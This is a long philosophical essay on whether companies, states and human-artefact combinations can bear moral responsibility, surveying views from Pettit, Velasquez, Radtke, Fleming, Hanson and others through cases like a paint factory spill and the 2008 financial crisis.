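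The condition about control faces a much older objection. In 1246 Pope Innocent IV argued that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body, because such a body was only a fictional person. Thomas Aquinas agreed, on the grounds that only individuals act. In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued similarly that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it by moving a body under his own direct control. A company has no body, so on his view the employees who sign its contracts and turn its valves originate everything we call its acts.

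Patricia Werhane, who defended corporate responsibility, replied that some acts can't be redescribed as the acts of individuals. When the purchasing clerk suspended the waste collections, he used authority that only the company's rules gave him, which a description of his physical movements alone would leave out.

Pettit considers the objection that a group controls nothing, because individuals do everything the group does and control what they do, and the same action can't be under the control of both a group and an individual. He denies that control has to be exclusive, and gives the example of water boiling in a closed flask until the flask breaks. A particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling also helps to explain the break, because the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Pettit says the boiling "programs" for the break and the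 molecule implements the program.

He thinks a company can stand in the same relation to its employees. Its rules ensure that someone will do a job, and that someone else will step in if that person doesn't. The employee is then responsible for being the one who did it, and the company for ensuring that someone would. The factory seems to fit this description, since anyone covering the technician's shift would have followed the same checklist. A business that would collapse without its owner doesn't fit, because nobody would take the owner's place.

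The flask analogy supports only part of Pettit's argument, as he half admits when he says that the mode of control is different. Boiling water doesn't respond to reasons. A company has the control he describes only if its rules produce a different result when it judges an act to be wrong. Many companies meet this condition, as when a board rejects a plan and the staff drop it. At the paint factory, no procedure allowed a judgement that the tank was dangerous to change the checklist. Pettit could reply that the company controlled its own procedures and could have created one.

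### As-if intentions and the fallacy of division

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez also denied that companies have intentions. He argued that people speak metaphorically when they say that a company intends something. In his view, a real intention can be present to a conscious mind, and a company has no single consciousness in which its plans could be present. He thought the procedures and policies that French appealed to could not turn a metaphorical intention into a real one.

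French had by then stopped relying on corporate desires and beliefs. He held that to intend something is to plan it, and that a company can plan without having anything like a human desire. Denis Arnold defended this in 2006 with Bratman's account of shared intention. On that account, people share an intention when each of them intends the joint activity, their individual plans fit together, and they all know this about one another. Arnold argued that a company's decision structure turns intentions shared in this way into a corporate intention. David Rönnegard objected that the account works only if every member of the company shares the intention. Few large companies would qualify, since some employees may not know what the directors are planning. This objection applies less to Pettit, because he regards shared intentions as the normal basis of group agency but not as essential to it, and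 he allows for alienated members who merely go along.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about minds in general. Functionalists hold that a state is an intention if it does what intentions do, such as guiding later choices and ruling out plans that conflict with it. A company's budget does both. Velasquez would say that the only intentions involved are those of the people who drew up the budget and follow it. Further facts about how companies work would not settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree on all of them. A drawback of Velasquez's criterion is that it denies intentions to anything without consciousness, however well it plans.

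In the same paper Velasquez accused his opponents of an elementary mistake, which he traced to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. Collectivists often argue that because a company did something that none of its members did, the company must be an agent separate from them. This doesn't follow. Five clerks can carry a desk that none of them could carry alone, without any additional agent helping them. Likewise, "the company polluted the river" may be true of the members together, though it is true of none of them individually.

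Collectivists can accept this and point out that their opponents are prone to a similar mistake, inferring that a company did no wrong because none of its members did. Pettit can add that his firm, unlike the clerks, keeps a body of judgements consistent over time, sometimes against the opinion of everyone in it. This makes the firm much more like an agent than the clerks with their desk. But a critic can still describe what happened as the workers acting together under a rule, and the voting example doesn't refute that description.

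### What success would cost

If companies are moral agents, they may have rights that few people want them to have. Donaldson raised this difficulty in 1982, when he asked whether French's moral persons should be able to vote. Hasnas (2018), in *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, turns the question into an argument against Pettit's position. He doesn't dispute that autonomy, normative judgement and self-control are the requirements for moral agency, or that companies have them. He argues as follows:

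1. On the conception of democracy that most liberal theorists support, everyone subject to the law has a right to vote.
2. Anyone with autonomy, normative judgement and self-control is subject to the law.
3. Companies, according to Pettit, have all three.
4. So companies in a liberal democracy should have the vote.

An obvious objection to giving a company a vote is that its shareholders and staff already vote, so they would be counted twice. Pettit's own argument for corporate autonomy weakens this objection, because if the company's judgements aren't those of its members, nobody has voted on its behalf. Hasnas maintains that Pettit's argument also undermines the strongest objection to a corporate vote.

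Hasnas thinks that other arguments for limiting corporate rights fail too, but defenders of corporate agency have some possible replies. Many countries refuse the vote to resident foreigners, who are subject to the law and are undoubtedly moral agents. If those countries are right, his opening premise is too strong. Also, unlike adults, companies can be created shortly before an election to gain extra votes, which is a reason to deny them the vote whatever their capacities are.

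In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler finds Hasnas's argument too narrow because it addresses only Pettit's account, relies on a contestable principle and deals only with voting. He replaces it with a broader argument. He defines a standard agent as anything with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being, and argues that we owe standard agents an important type of moral concern that we don't owe companies. He concludes that companies are not standard agents.

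Leffler supports this with comparisons between companies and people. People may join any political party they like, but if companies could do the same, they could artificially swell a party's membership. In another case, a president has to settle a dispute between workers who want a 5 per cent rise and employers who want to invest the money instead. The president's advisers report that either outcome would satisfy desires equally well and that no other effects are worth considering. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers. He also imagines a man who drives a car that burns a great deal of fuel and spreads misinformation about the climate. The man may deserve anger, but nobody should kill or maim him. If a coal company did the same amount of damage, it would seem appropriate to shut it down or break it up.

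Several philosophers have given answers to objections of this kind, and Leffler discusses them:

- Kenneth Silver accepts that companies are owed moral consideration but thinks they may not need many of the rights that people value. A business might care about the security of its assets and its returns to shareholders, and not about life or liberty.
- Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, a group of people organised in the right way is probably conscious.
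- Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener hold that we owe organisations some concern, though much less than we owe people, because group agency is a valuable achievement.
- Kendy Hess separates moral agency from personhood, so that a company can have moral duties without having the rights of a person.

Leffler replies to Silver that we may treat companies worse than people, not just differently. In the coal company case, his reply assumes that being broken up is as bad for a company as being maimed is for a person, which Silver could deny. The wage dispute is harder for Silver to answer, because Leffler stipulates that the companies would gain as much desire satisfaction from winning as the workers would. Leffler replies to Schwitzgebel that a theory that implies companies are conscious is probably mistaken. He doubts Lovett and Riedener's claim because he doesn't see why complex action should be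 valuable in itself.

His own explanation is that companies have no conscious experience. They resemble the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which function just as people do but feel nothing. Like Velasquez, he thinks that a state nobody could experience isn't a mental state at all, so companies only mimic agents. At most they are "notable", which means people should take some account of them but may let human interests decide how.

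Hess's answer is the most useful one for Pettit, whose conditions don't mention human psychology. Pettit can agree that companies are not standard agents and still hold that they are moral agents. Leffler concedes that his argument has little bearing on whether companies are moral agents. He thinks a company without experiences might still have working equivalents of the abilities that make praise and blame appropriate, though he suspects that many existing companies lack them.

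A company could then be responsible for what it does even though we owe it very little. This would weaken the defence of the agency requirement that appeals to fairness, as Wolf's argument about JoJo does. If people may shut a company down without considering whether this is fair to it, fairness to the company is hardly a reason not to blame it. Its employees and shareholders may still have a complaint if the punishment falls on them. Watson's defence doesn't depend on fairness, so it still applies to any company that can't understand what people demand of it when they blame it.

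## The case for responsibility without agency

French, Pettit and Velasquez agree on little about companies, but all three accept the agency requirement. Dempsey rejects it in *Corporations and Non‐Agential Moral Responsibility*. If he is right, the villagers could be right to blame the paint company even if Velasquez is correct that companies have no minds.

### Dempsey's morally significant systems

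Dempsey argues that a corporate entity can bear responsibility if it is a "morally significant system", meaning a non-agential system that moral agents have created.

Dempsey's doctoral thesis, *Business Ethics & Collective Responsibility*, develops two models of a business that is responsible in its own right. In the first, the business meets the usual conditions for moral agency. The second is for organisations whose complex structures "mediate the actions of the moral agents that populate them", which he thinks can be responsible without agency. He still allows that some companies may be moral agents.

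The idea of mediation fits the factory well, since the company's arrangements turned the opening of a valve into the poisoning of a village.

On its own, though, Dempsey's short definition covers too much. A bridge is a system of parts, and the engineers who created it are moral agents. If it collapses under a bus, that matters morally, but nobody thinks the bridge is to blame. Dempsey can answer that he is talking about corporate entities, and that a bridge has no members whose acts it could mediate. But a town's one-way system has drivers who populate it as well as planners who created it, and it can turn careful driving into a queue that delays an ambulance. People might blame the planners, or nobody, but they wouldn't blame the one-way system. So a company can't be responsible just because moral agents created it or because it transforms what people do. Unlike a one-way system, a company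 also pursues goals.

### Radtke and the financial crisis

Radtke (2019), in *Personhood, Collective Intention and Corporate Moral Responsibility*, contrasts two views of collective intention. On the state-of-mind view, a collective can be responsible only if it is sufficiently like a natural agent. On the course-of-action view, which Radtke defends, responsibility depends on what the collective plans, what it carries out and what results, even if the collective is only an intentional system.

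Velasquez holds the state-of-mind view, since he thinks a real intention must be present to a conscious mind. French, his opponent in the earlier debate, also held it in 1979, when he looked for a corporate desire and a corporate belief. They disagreed about whether companies have the required states of mind. French's later position, that to intend something is to plan it, is much closer to Radtke's.

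Radtke's case study is the global financial crisis of 2007–08. In the years before it, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could keep up payments only if house prices kept rising. Banks bought these loans, pooled them and sold investors securities funded by the borrowers' repayments. When prices fell, borrowers defaulted and the securities lost much of their value. Banks in several countries failed or needed rescuing, but hardly any senior American bankers went to prison.

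On what Radtke calls the dominant legal theory, a corporation is a fiction that reduces to its participants. Responsibility for a bank's part in the crisis would therefore have to be assigned to its loan buyers, analysts and sales staff one at a time. Some of them lied and are responsible for lying, but many others did small, fairly ordinary jobs, and their individual faults may add up to much less than the bank's wrong. Radtke points out that American corporations have meanwhile accumulated constitutional rights as legal persons. This combination benefits banks, which can claim rights as persons while complaints against them are treated as complaints about individual employees.

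He concludes that financial corporations must be open to legal, social and moral responsibility if financial stability and democratic processes are to survive. This is a reason to want banks to be responsible, but, like Pettit's worry about people who incorporate to escape blame, it isn't evidence that they are. The crisis is also a messy example, since many banks, mortgage lenders, rating agencies and regulators contributed to it and no single bank planned it. On the course-of-action view, each bank can be responsible for what it did, but there may still be no single answer to who is responsible for the crisis.

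### The argument and four test cases

In the abstract of his thesis, Radtke asserts that corporations act collectively and intentionally, are irreducible and conversable, and lack both agency and intentional states of mind. The following argument is a reconstruction of how these claims might support his conclusion, and the reasons for and against each step are also reconstructions.

1. The company plans and carries out courses of action that matter morally.
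2. These courses of action do not reduce to the acts of its members.
3. The company is conversable: people can address it with reasons, and it can answer for its commitments in word and conduct.
4. Anything of which all this is true is a proper target of moral responsibility.
5. All this can be true of something that has no states of mind of its own.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that the company is morally responsible, which Pettit would accept. The argument contradicts the agency requirement only when premise 5 is added, because something without states of mind can't be a moral agent.

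Four cases test the premises. In two of them, a hurricane and a bridge each kill people. In a third, a pension scheme runs on a deed that its founders wrote in 1960 and that nobody has the power to alter. The scheme collects contributions, invests them by a formula and pays pensions. It grants a widow's pension only if the couple married before the husband retired, so a woman who married a pensioner and nursed him for fifteen years gets nothing.

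The bank has a five-year plan to become a leading seller of mortgage securities. It rewards its loan buyers for volume. When sound loans run short, its credit committee relaxes the standard slightly, and again the next year. The risk office tests the securities with a model based on twenty years of rising house prices, and the sales staff pass on the results in good faith. Suppose every step is reasonable given what the person taking it knows. Thousands of borrowers still lose their homes, and the investors lose their savings.

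#### Planning and carrying out

The hurricane and the bridge have effects but no courses of action. The bridge has a function, but if something stops it from carrying traffic, it won't try another way.

The bank does try other ways. It responds to a shortage of loans by changing its standard, and it would have responded to a new regulation by changing something else. Like the paint company, it meets Bennett's unity condition. The pension scheme falls in between. It has carried out a course of action for decades, and much depends on it, but its founders made the plan and the scheme cannot make another.

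Someone who holds the state-of-mind view may object that "plan" is already a mental word. But the bank's plan consists of targets, budgets and instructions, which settle what its departments do and rule out alternatives. An investigator could establish these facts without deciding whether the bank has a mind.

#### More than the members' acts

Everyone agrees that a bank does nothing unless some person does something, so the claim that its conduct doesn't reduce to its members' acts can't mean that the bank acts without anyone acting.

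Kendy Hess offers one way to understand it, in an account of corporate agency that Salviato (2024) discusses at length in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?* The paper's example is a retailer called Elvish. Its marketing department reports a change in what customers want. The sales department asks the purchasing department whether new contracts with the meat suppliers would cost too much. The suppliers, who have noticed the same change, agree to revise the contracts without raising prices, and the store managers receive a new plan for their shelves. Elvish has become greener, although no department needed to have that aim and every employee may be indifferent to the environment. Hess includes in the company's structure both written rules and informal pressures, such as office politics, shared prejudices and what colleagues expect of one another. A new chief executive who sincerely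 wants a greener company may find that these pressures allow only greener advertising.

Salviato doesn't think this makes Elvish an agent. Hess compares a company's reliance on its employees with a person's reliance on neurons. Salviato replies that employees, unlike neurons, are free agents who can refuse to do what the company requires. He concludes, much as Velasquez did, that only individuals act and that they alone are responsible.

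Radtke can concede that the bank isn't an autonomous agent, since he never claimed it was. Salviato's reply is less convincing as an attempt to trace the whole wrong back to individuals. The factory technician was free to leave the valve shut, but had no reason to. Freedom to disobey makes people responsible for a wrong only if they could have known there was something to refuse. Salviato himself accepts that blaming individuals often doesn't account for the whole wrong, either because the harm arose from many small contributions or because a policy or a corporate culture produced it. His remedy is to assign "structural responsibility" to everyone who helps create or maintain the company's structure, possibly including its customers. But he grants that this isn't really blame, since these people broke no moral obligation, so even if he is right, nobody is to blame for the rest of the wrong.

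He also imagines a company that has replaced all its employees with humanoid machines built to carry out any task it demands. He thinks such a company might count as an autonomous agent, because its members would work like organs. Oddly, this would make the bank a candidate for blame only after it had replaced everyone who might have objected with machines, even if it followed the same plan and ruined the same borrowers.

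The case should not rest too heavily on irreducibility, however, since a traffic jam isn't what any of the drivers intended either. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described a lone robber who holds up a carriage of train passengers. Together they could easily have overpowered him, but nobody had a duty to be the hero who went first. Feinberg thought there could be a fault in the group even though no individual was at fault. Even so, the group had no plan, and afterwards there is nobody to address except the individual passengers. The pension scheme raises a different doubt. No administrator chose to leave the widow with nothing, but the founders wrote the rule and could see what it would do. Her loss may reduce to their act, much as the damage from a landmine reduces to the act of whoever laid it, whereas the bank's conduct has no such author.

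#### Being open to reasons

Nobody can reason with a hurricane or a bridge. If the widow writes to the pension scheme, an administrator will reply politely, quoting the rule. The scheme can therefore answer her in words, but her arguments cannot change what it does next.

Suppose someone adds a clause to the deed that allows a board of trustees to amend it. The trustees can consider the widow's letter at their next meeting and change the rule if they agree with her. On the course-of-action view, this one clause could turn the scheme from something like a machine into something responsible. That is less strange than it sounds, because the trustees can now consider her case on the scheme's behalf. If they turn it down, the scheme has refused her, whereas before the change it merely continued to treat her as it had.

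A more awkward consequence is that founders could keep a scheme beyond blame by making its rules impossible to change. They would be responsible for starting something that nobody could correct, but after their deaths the scheme would still be beyond blame under the course-of-action view.

The bank passes easily because a regulator can ask why it relaxed its standards, its board can give reasons and promise to stop, and its departments can keep the promise.

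| | Created by moral agents | Plans and carries out courses of action | More than people's individual acts | Conversable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | No | No | No conduct to reduce | No |
| Bridge | Yes | No | No conduct to reduce | No |
| Pension scheme | Yes | Carries out, can't plan | Doubtful | In words only |
| Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Why this should be enough

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the premise Radtke's opponents are most likely to reject. The best support for it comes from the reasons given for the agency requirement. Watson saw little point in addressing a demand to something that can't understand it, but a conversable bank can reply and change what it does. The appeal to fairness is weak if we owe companies hardly anything.

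This shows that two arguments for a stricter standard don't clearly succeed against companies, but it doesn't show that the looser standard is right. Young children seem to be a counterexample. A six-year-old makes plans and carries them out, and what she does isn't reducible to what anyone else does. People can reason with her, and up to a point she answers for what she promised. Yet Strawson lists young children among those we exempt. Radtke could reply that the child is only partly conversable, because she forgets her commitments and can't yet follow many reasons. Parents do hold children responsible for more as these abilities improve. If conversability comes in degrees, responsibility should too, and a badly organised company might be less responsible than a well-organised one. That would reward bad organisation unless people could also blame the company for failing to improve.

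Some philosophers try to avoid conditions of this kind. Salviato describes a strategy based on Strawson, in which it is enough for responsibility that people resent companies and expect decent conduct from them. But people also curse the weather, so to exclude hurricanes, a follower of Strawson has to say which things can take part in a relationship of mutual demands, and the answer will closely resemble conversability.

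#### Without states of mind

A company can take in a reason through employees who understand it. Somebody has to understand the regulator's letter, for example, but the bank's employees can do that. Premise 5 is only that the bank needs no states of mind of its own in addition to theirs.

Kenneth Silver defends a similar view of action in *Group Action Without Group Minds*. Most philosophical accounts of action require beliefs, desires or intentions, so whether groups can act seems to depend on whether they can have such states. Silver offers a more general account that doesn't mention mental states, and argues that a group's members can fill the role that these states play when an individual acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, someone can hold that talk of a group's intentions is not merely metaphorical without accepting that a group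 mind has those intentions.

If Silver is right, a bank can act without having a mind. But this helps Radtke less than it seems to, because it is natural to call anything that acts an agent. People might just as well conclude from Silver's account that agency doesn't require a mind.

### Can anything be conversable and not an agent?

"Conversable" is Pettit's word, and he applies it to agents. His argument for corporate responsibility is a syllogism:

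1. Conversable agents are fit to bear responsibility.
2. Corporations are conversable agents.
3. Therefore corporations are fit to bear responsibility.

Radtke holds that a system can be conversable without being an agent, but this isn't obvious. For Pettit, even a minimal agent must have "a unified epistemic vision and a coherent practical agenda". Suppose the bank promises the regulator in March that it will stop buying loans without proof of the borrower's income, and a batch of such loans arrives in June. To keep its promise, the bank has to register that the proof is missing, connect this with what it said in March, and turn the batch away. This requires a purpose, a representation and an action that fits them. A system that couldn't do this might produce sentences about its commitments, but it wouldn't be answering for them. So anything conversable in both word and conduct is an agent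 in Pettit's sense.

Radtke can accept this, because he denies corporations only the kind of agency that involves states of mind. On his view, the bank would be a minimal agent but not a full or moral agent. This makes "non-agential" a misleading label, but the position is consistent, and the agency requirement concerns moral agents.

The objection can be restated, though. A conversable bank takes in moral reasons and changes its conduct because of them. If doing so counts as grasping those reasons, then every conversable company is a moral agent, and Dempsey and Radtke have not found an exception to the agency requirement.

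Suppose the bank scores every complaint and withdraws any product whose complaints score too high. If the score measures the chance of a fine, a borrower's letter about losing her home may well lead the bank to withdraw her type of mortgage. But the bank would be responding to the fine, and her reason would have had no effect on it. If the score instead measures how much harm the letter reveals, whether or not anybody could sue, the bank does respond to her reason, and it will do the same for other customers and products. The clerk who scores the letter understands it, but the bank feels nothing, and nobody needs to understand or care about the overall pattern of responses.

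A functionalist would probably say that this bank grasps moral reasons, because it functions as something that grasps them would. Velasquez would deny it. If the functionalist is right, the bank is a moral agent and Pettit's argument covers it. If Velasquez is right, the bank is responsible only if responding to moral reasons is enough for responsibility, even without understanding them. Radtke can therefore blame the bank without settling the dispute about minds, which is an advantage. But if functionalism about minds is true, his position differs from Pettit's only in wording.

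### Is it only liability under another name?

A critic could accept nearly all of this and still object that it is no longer about moral responsibility. Courts already make banks pay for the consequences of what they do, and "non-agential moral responsibility" may be only this legal liability combined with some indignation.

Salviato ends up close to this view. He thinks companies aren't blameworthy, but that there may be pragmatic reasons to treat them as if they were, such as the needs of the law or the value of expressing condemnation. He holds that blame requires a response from its target, and that when people blame a company, individuals respond, not the company. In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Hasnas (2012) recommends giving up the search for the conditions of moral agency and looking at what corporate responsibility would do in practice. He concludes that corporate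 responsibility is ethically acceptable only if it doesn't authorise punishing corporations as collective entities, and that this makes the debate "virtually pointless".

Liability differs from the responsibility at issue here in at least two ways. First, it can pass to someone else. The bank's insurer can take over its debt to the investors, but the bank is still the one that sold them the securities, and an apology from the insurer would be absurd. Second, strict liability ignores fault. Imagine that a competitor of the paint company reviews its checklists every year and spills solvent only because a supplier falsified a label. Under a strict rule, a court would make both companies pay. On the course-of-action view, the competitor has an excuse but the paint company doesn't, because in pursuit of its own profit it kept dangerous procedures that nobody had the job of checking.

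Hasnas's conclusion depends on the assumption that little is left of responsibility once punishment is ruled out. But the villagers also want the company to explain itself, admit that it did wrong and change its procedures. They might reasonably want this even if no court could fine the company.

Salviato's point about who responds is harder to answer. When a manager tells the villagers that the company is sorry, any shame is hers. But she can also promise that the company will pay for new wells. If she resigns the next day, her remorse goes with her, but the promise still binds the company. So the company does give the villagers a response they can rely on, though not the kind Salviato thinks blame requires.

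The critic can also ask, as Porter and colleagues would, what moral duty the company failed in. Some duties are easy to explain on the course-of-action view, since a conversable company makes promises and signs contracts, and whoever can undertake a commitment can break it. But the paint company never promised the village anything. Radtke would have to say that a system which can take account of other people's safety in its plans has a duty to do so, whether or not it understands why. His opponents will say that a duty nobody could understand is only a standard of good design, like a safe load for a bridge. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people can present the standard to the company and the company can adopt it. But its ability to adopt the standard doesn't obviously show that it had a duty before anyone raised the matter.

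In Shoemaker's terms, the argument is compatible with attributability and supports answerability in at least a functional sense, because people can demand the company's reasons and get them changed. It doesn't show that the company is accountable, since none of the five premises implies that it has any feeling for other people's interests. The argument therefore supports more than liability but less than Dempsey wants, which is for companies to bear the same kind of desert-based responsibility as individual people.

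### Responsibility without corporate rights

French treated companies as full moral persons, so he gave them the rights of persons as well as the blame. The course-of-action view does not imply that companies have these rights. A bank can plan, outlast its staff and answer for its promises even if nothing is good or bad for the bank itself. In that case, people would have no reason to protect it for its own sake. This fits Radtke's concern about American law, where corporations have gained constitutional rights by being treated as persons. On his view, a court or a citizen can hold a corporation responsible without first declaring it a person. Legislators might still grant companies rights for other reasons, such as protecting their owners or workers.

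Dempsey argues in his thesis that blaming a company does not excuse its members, because organisational responsibility brings distinct standards for judging them. In *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture* (2015), he develops one such standard. He takes a corporate culture to consist of intrinsic values that members share and that underlie the organisation's goals. By sharing these values, members give one another reasons to act on them. If the values will predictably promote wrongdoing, everyone who took part in the culture is to some degree complicit in the wrongdoing that results.

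At the bank, this would include an analyst who never sold a security but admired the colleagues who sold the most and let them know it. It would probably not include the night technician at the paint factory, who followed a checklist but may never have shared the values behind it or cared what the company spent on waste.

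## Whether the target must be an entity in its own right

Someone could accept that responsibility doesn't require a mind and still doubt that there is a paint company for the villagers to blame, because it isn't obvious that anything exists beyond the employees, the shareholders, the factory and an entry in a public register.

Whether the target is an entity in its own right is a separate question from whether it is an agent. A boulder exists but isn't an agent. A gang of smugglers pursues its aims with some skill, although no law created it. A shell company exists legally but may do nothing. Hull (2023) mentions in *Corporate Moral Responsibility* that his wife's company had to file documents every year long before it did any paid work.

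### Three legal theories of the corporation

On the aggregate theory, a company is just the people who take part in it, and its name is shorthand for them. Responsibility for the spill would then fall on some or all of these people. But it is hard to say which, because the employees were careful and some of the shareholders may have bought their shares the day after the spill. The theory also fits company law badly. As Hull explains, money that investors put into a company then belongs to the company, so an investor who wants it back normally has to find someone to buy her shares. Unlike partners in an ordinary partnership, shareholders and employees do not owe the business's debts. An aggregate theorist can reply that these are only terms on which people agree to do business with one another, but the villagers never agreed to any terms.

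On the fiction theory, a company is a person only because the law treats it as one. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1819 that a corporation is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". Such a being can be legally liable, since the law that creates it can also make it pay. Moral responsibility is harder to assign to it. Pope Innocent IV thought that a fictional person could not be excommunicated, and someone might argue that it cannot be blamed either.

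But the word "fiction" is misleading here, because a company can owe people money and a fictional character like Robin Hood can't. Hull argues that companies are institutional facts, a notion he takes from the philosopher John Searle. Money is the usual example. A banknote is worth something only because people accept it, but anyone who loses one is really poorer. So a company can be real even though it depends on law and custom.

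On the real-entity theory, a company exists in its own right, and the law recognises it rather than inventing it. Hull defends a version of this theory in which a working company consists of a legal entity that owns things, the people under contract to it, and the roles and relationships that connect them. In his view, the whole depends on its employees but is distinct from them. Hull took these three elements from Velasquez, who had considered each in turn and argued that none could make a company responsible. If Hull is right, the company itself can be responsible, and its employees may also be responsible for their own part. But being a real entity is not enough for responsibility, since a hurricane is also a real entity.

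Radtke holds that we can hold corporations responsible without first settling what they are. This is plausible up to a point. A supplier can know that the paint company owes him for forty drums of solvent without having any view about what companies are, and the villagers' complaint need not depend on such a view either. But Radtke also holds that corporations are irreducible to their participants, which the aggregate theory denies. He can therefore leave open only whether a company is a legal construction or a real entity.

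### States as characters in a play

The political theorist Sean Fleming has worked out in some detail how something could be responsible without being an agent or even, in a sense, being real. His subject is the state. Fleming (2017), in *Moral agents and legal persons*, distinguishes two theories of why people should hold states responsible and not only individuals:

- On the agential theory, a state is a moral agent much like a human being. Most philosophers and scholars of international relations who write on the subject hold this theory, which resembles Pettit's view of companies.
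- On the functional theory, which prevails in international law, a state is a legal person that acts through individuals, much as an employer acts through employees. It needs officials whose acts count as its own, but no mind.

In 2017 Fleming recommended the functional theory to philosophers. It avoids the usual objections to corporate moral agency and helps explain why international law does not hold states criminally responsible. He suggested that states might be "moral principals", meaning that others act on their behalf.

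He later came to think that both theories rely too heavily on comparisons with individuals. In an interview with Wessels, *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, he says that the agential theory models the state on a defendant in court and the functional theory models it on an employer liable for what employees do. He finds both comparisons useful but easily misleading, since a national debt is not much like a household's. His book *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020) starts from Thomas Hobbes instead.

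Hobbes used the word "person" both for someone who speaks and acts for another and for whoever or whatever is represented. When a lawyer speaks for a client, either of them could be the "person". In his *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming argues that Hobbes's state is a person in the way a character is, not in the way an actor is, as many readers have assumed. Like Hamlet, who does nothing unless somebody plays him, the state does nothing unless somebody acts in its name. Hobbes's own examples include a bridge, which has no will and cannot speak. An overseer can have the authority to act for the bridge, and it can then have rights and obligations. If the overseer borrows money for repairs and then retires, the bridge still owes the money.

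Fleming's theory is that states are responsible for the actions of their authorised representatives. He doesn't apply it to paint factories, but it would explain simply whose act the spill was, without depending on what the company believed. The technician opened the valve on the company's instructions, in a job the company had given him, so the company opened the valve. If he had emptied a can of his own solvent into the drain on his day off, that would not have been the company's act.

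However, the conditions for authority must not be too strict. In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming attributes the atrocities of Argentina's last military regime to Argentina, because a substantial number of Argentines probably accepted the regime as legitimate. If only good governments could act for a state, he argues, no authoritarian state would ever be responsible for anything. Similarly, if a company could disown any act its code of conduct forbids, it would never have done anything wrong.

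Fleming sees a further advantage in treating the state as a character, because a character has no claim to freedom and people can decide how to play it. If the state were a genuine moral agent, it might have such a claim, even against its own citizens.

But Fleming doesn't think that his account makes it just to hold states responsible. Young Greeks have to repay debts that earlier governments ran up, and Iraqis had to pay for a war started by a dictator who terrorised them. By the standards that apply between individuals, he says, this looks like guilt by association, but he defends the practice as politically legitimate under certain conditions. So he has shown how an act and an obligation can belong to something that has no mind, but not why anyone should resent it. The villagers could use his account to show that the company owes them new wells, but they would need another argument to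 show that it deserves their anger.

### Responsibility spread over people and things

Companies and states have names, offices and people who speak for them, but some writers on technology ascribe actions to much looser combinations of people and objects.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, discusses Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donated organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between participating countries. Hanson asks whether only the programmers and users are responsible for the ranking. He starts with a simpler case, a student looking up a book in a library's online catalogue. Hanson argues that if an action needs several participants, human or not, all of them together perform it, whereas on the usual view the student performs the search and the catalogue is a tool.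 He calls such combinations extended agencies. Since moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever or whatever performed it, he concludes that it may belong to the student, the database and the computers as a whole.

An earlier paper, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), explicitly treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), the philosopher of science Ronald Giere replied that an object doesn't become morally responsible for an outcome just because the outcome couldn't have happened without it. For example, the factory's valve was necessary for the spill, but nobody should blame the valve.

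Hanson's later paper partly answers Giere's objection. He thinks it would be unwise to call computers responsible in their own right, given the doubts about whether they have mental qualities. He assigns responsibility to the whole rather than to its parts, so the valve bears no responsibility by itself and the objection no longer applies directly.

It is still unclear where the whole ends. The villagers' wells were as necessary to the poisoning as the valve was. If everything necessary to an act belonged to the subject that performed it, the wells would be part of the culprit, and perhaps the villagers who dug them would be too. Hanson would presumably say that the wells weren't participants. But to explain why the valve took part in the act and the wells were only affected by it, he would have to mention what somebody was using the valve for. The boundary of the extended agency then depends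 on the purposes of the people inside it.

He also expects the objection that nobody punishes the computers when something goes wrong. He replies that punishment comes after a finding of responsibility, as a sentence comes after a verdict, so it can't be what makes someone responsible. He adds that people do, in a way, punish combinations. A court that suspends a reckless driver's licence breaks up the combination of driver and car, as a parent does with child and toy by taking away a toy the child won't share.

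The reply about verdicts is sound, but the example of the driver counts against Hanson's view. Losing a licence penalises the driver and doesn't affect the car. The penalty is also possible only because the driver still exists weeks later. Hanson says that most extended agencies form for a particular task and dissolve afterwards. The agency that acted has therefore usually gone by the time anyone complains, and the complaint has to go to one of the people who belonged to it.

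*AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), keeps the focus on the person. They describe a taxi driver who can't find her way without a navigation app. They distinguish a person extended by a device from a collective whose members are the person and the device, because the device isn't autonomous. The app may change what the driver can do, and such devices may even affect whether someone is fit to be held responsible. This avoids the problems of boundaries and time, since the driver can still be found after she switches off the app, but it does so by returning to an ordinary human target.

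#### Johnson's triad and Brey's moral factors

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson also treats people and artefacts as acting together, but she draws more cautious conclusions. She argues that computer systems are "moral entities" but not moral agents, because they lack mental states and, in particular, never freely form an intention to act. They still differ from natural objects, because somebody has designed them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. When a computer does something, Johnson thinks the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute, and that all three should be open to moral evaluation.

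Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. She thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods. The designer and the user may not know exactly what the program will do, but she thinks they are still connected to the result, and that their not knowing shows they were taking a risk.

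We can evaluate an artefact without blaming it, and Johnson's account doesn't require anyone to blame the mine. It also doesn't supply a new target made up of the designer, the mine and the soldiers. When the child dies, the designer and the soldiers may have been dead for decades, and they may never have met. If anyone is left to answer for the mine, it is probably the state whose army laid it, because the state has continued to have governments with authority to speak for it. No one has ever had that authority for the designer, mine and soldiers as a group.

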